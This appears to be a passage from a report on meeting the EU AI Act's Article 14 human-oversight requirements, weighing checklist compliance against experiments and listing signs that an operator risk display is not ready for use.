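Without settled standards, a company could try to satisfy Article 14 with a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give example items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about overtrust. They warn that oversight can fail even when every item is checked, and the failed briefing about rare hazards suggests they are right. Alternatively, a company could measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. This is expensive, and they note that results from one setting may not carry over to another. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

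### Signs that a display is not ready

The cut-offs in this list are suggestions, and a designer should fix them before testing begins.

- More than one operator in ten can't name the event, the period and the assumption after reading the alert once.
- Operators miss as many violations with the probability as with the alert alone, in a test large enough to detect a useful difference.
- When the display shows 3% for a dangerous moment, operators intervene no more often than at moments where 3% is correct, even though the camera picture shows the danger.
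- An automatic stop at the same threshold has a lower total cost than the operator and monitor together.
- The slowest tenth of responses come after the intervention has stopped working.
- The share of staged alerts that operators answer falls from one quarter to the next.
- On trips where chance withheld the alert, the 95% interval for the violation rate excludes the average probability that the monitor computed.
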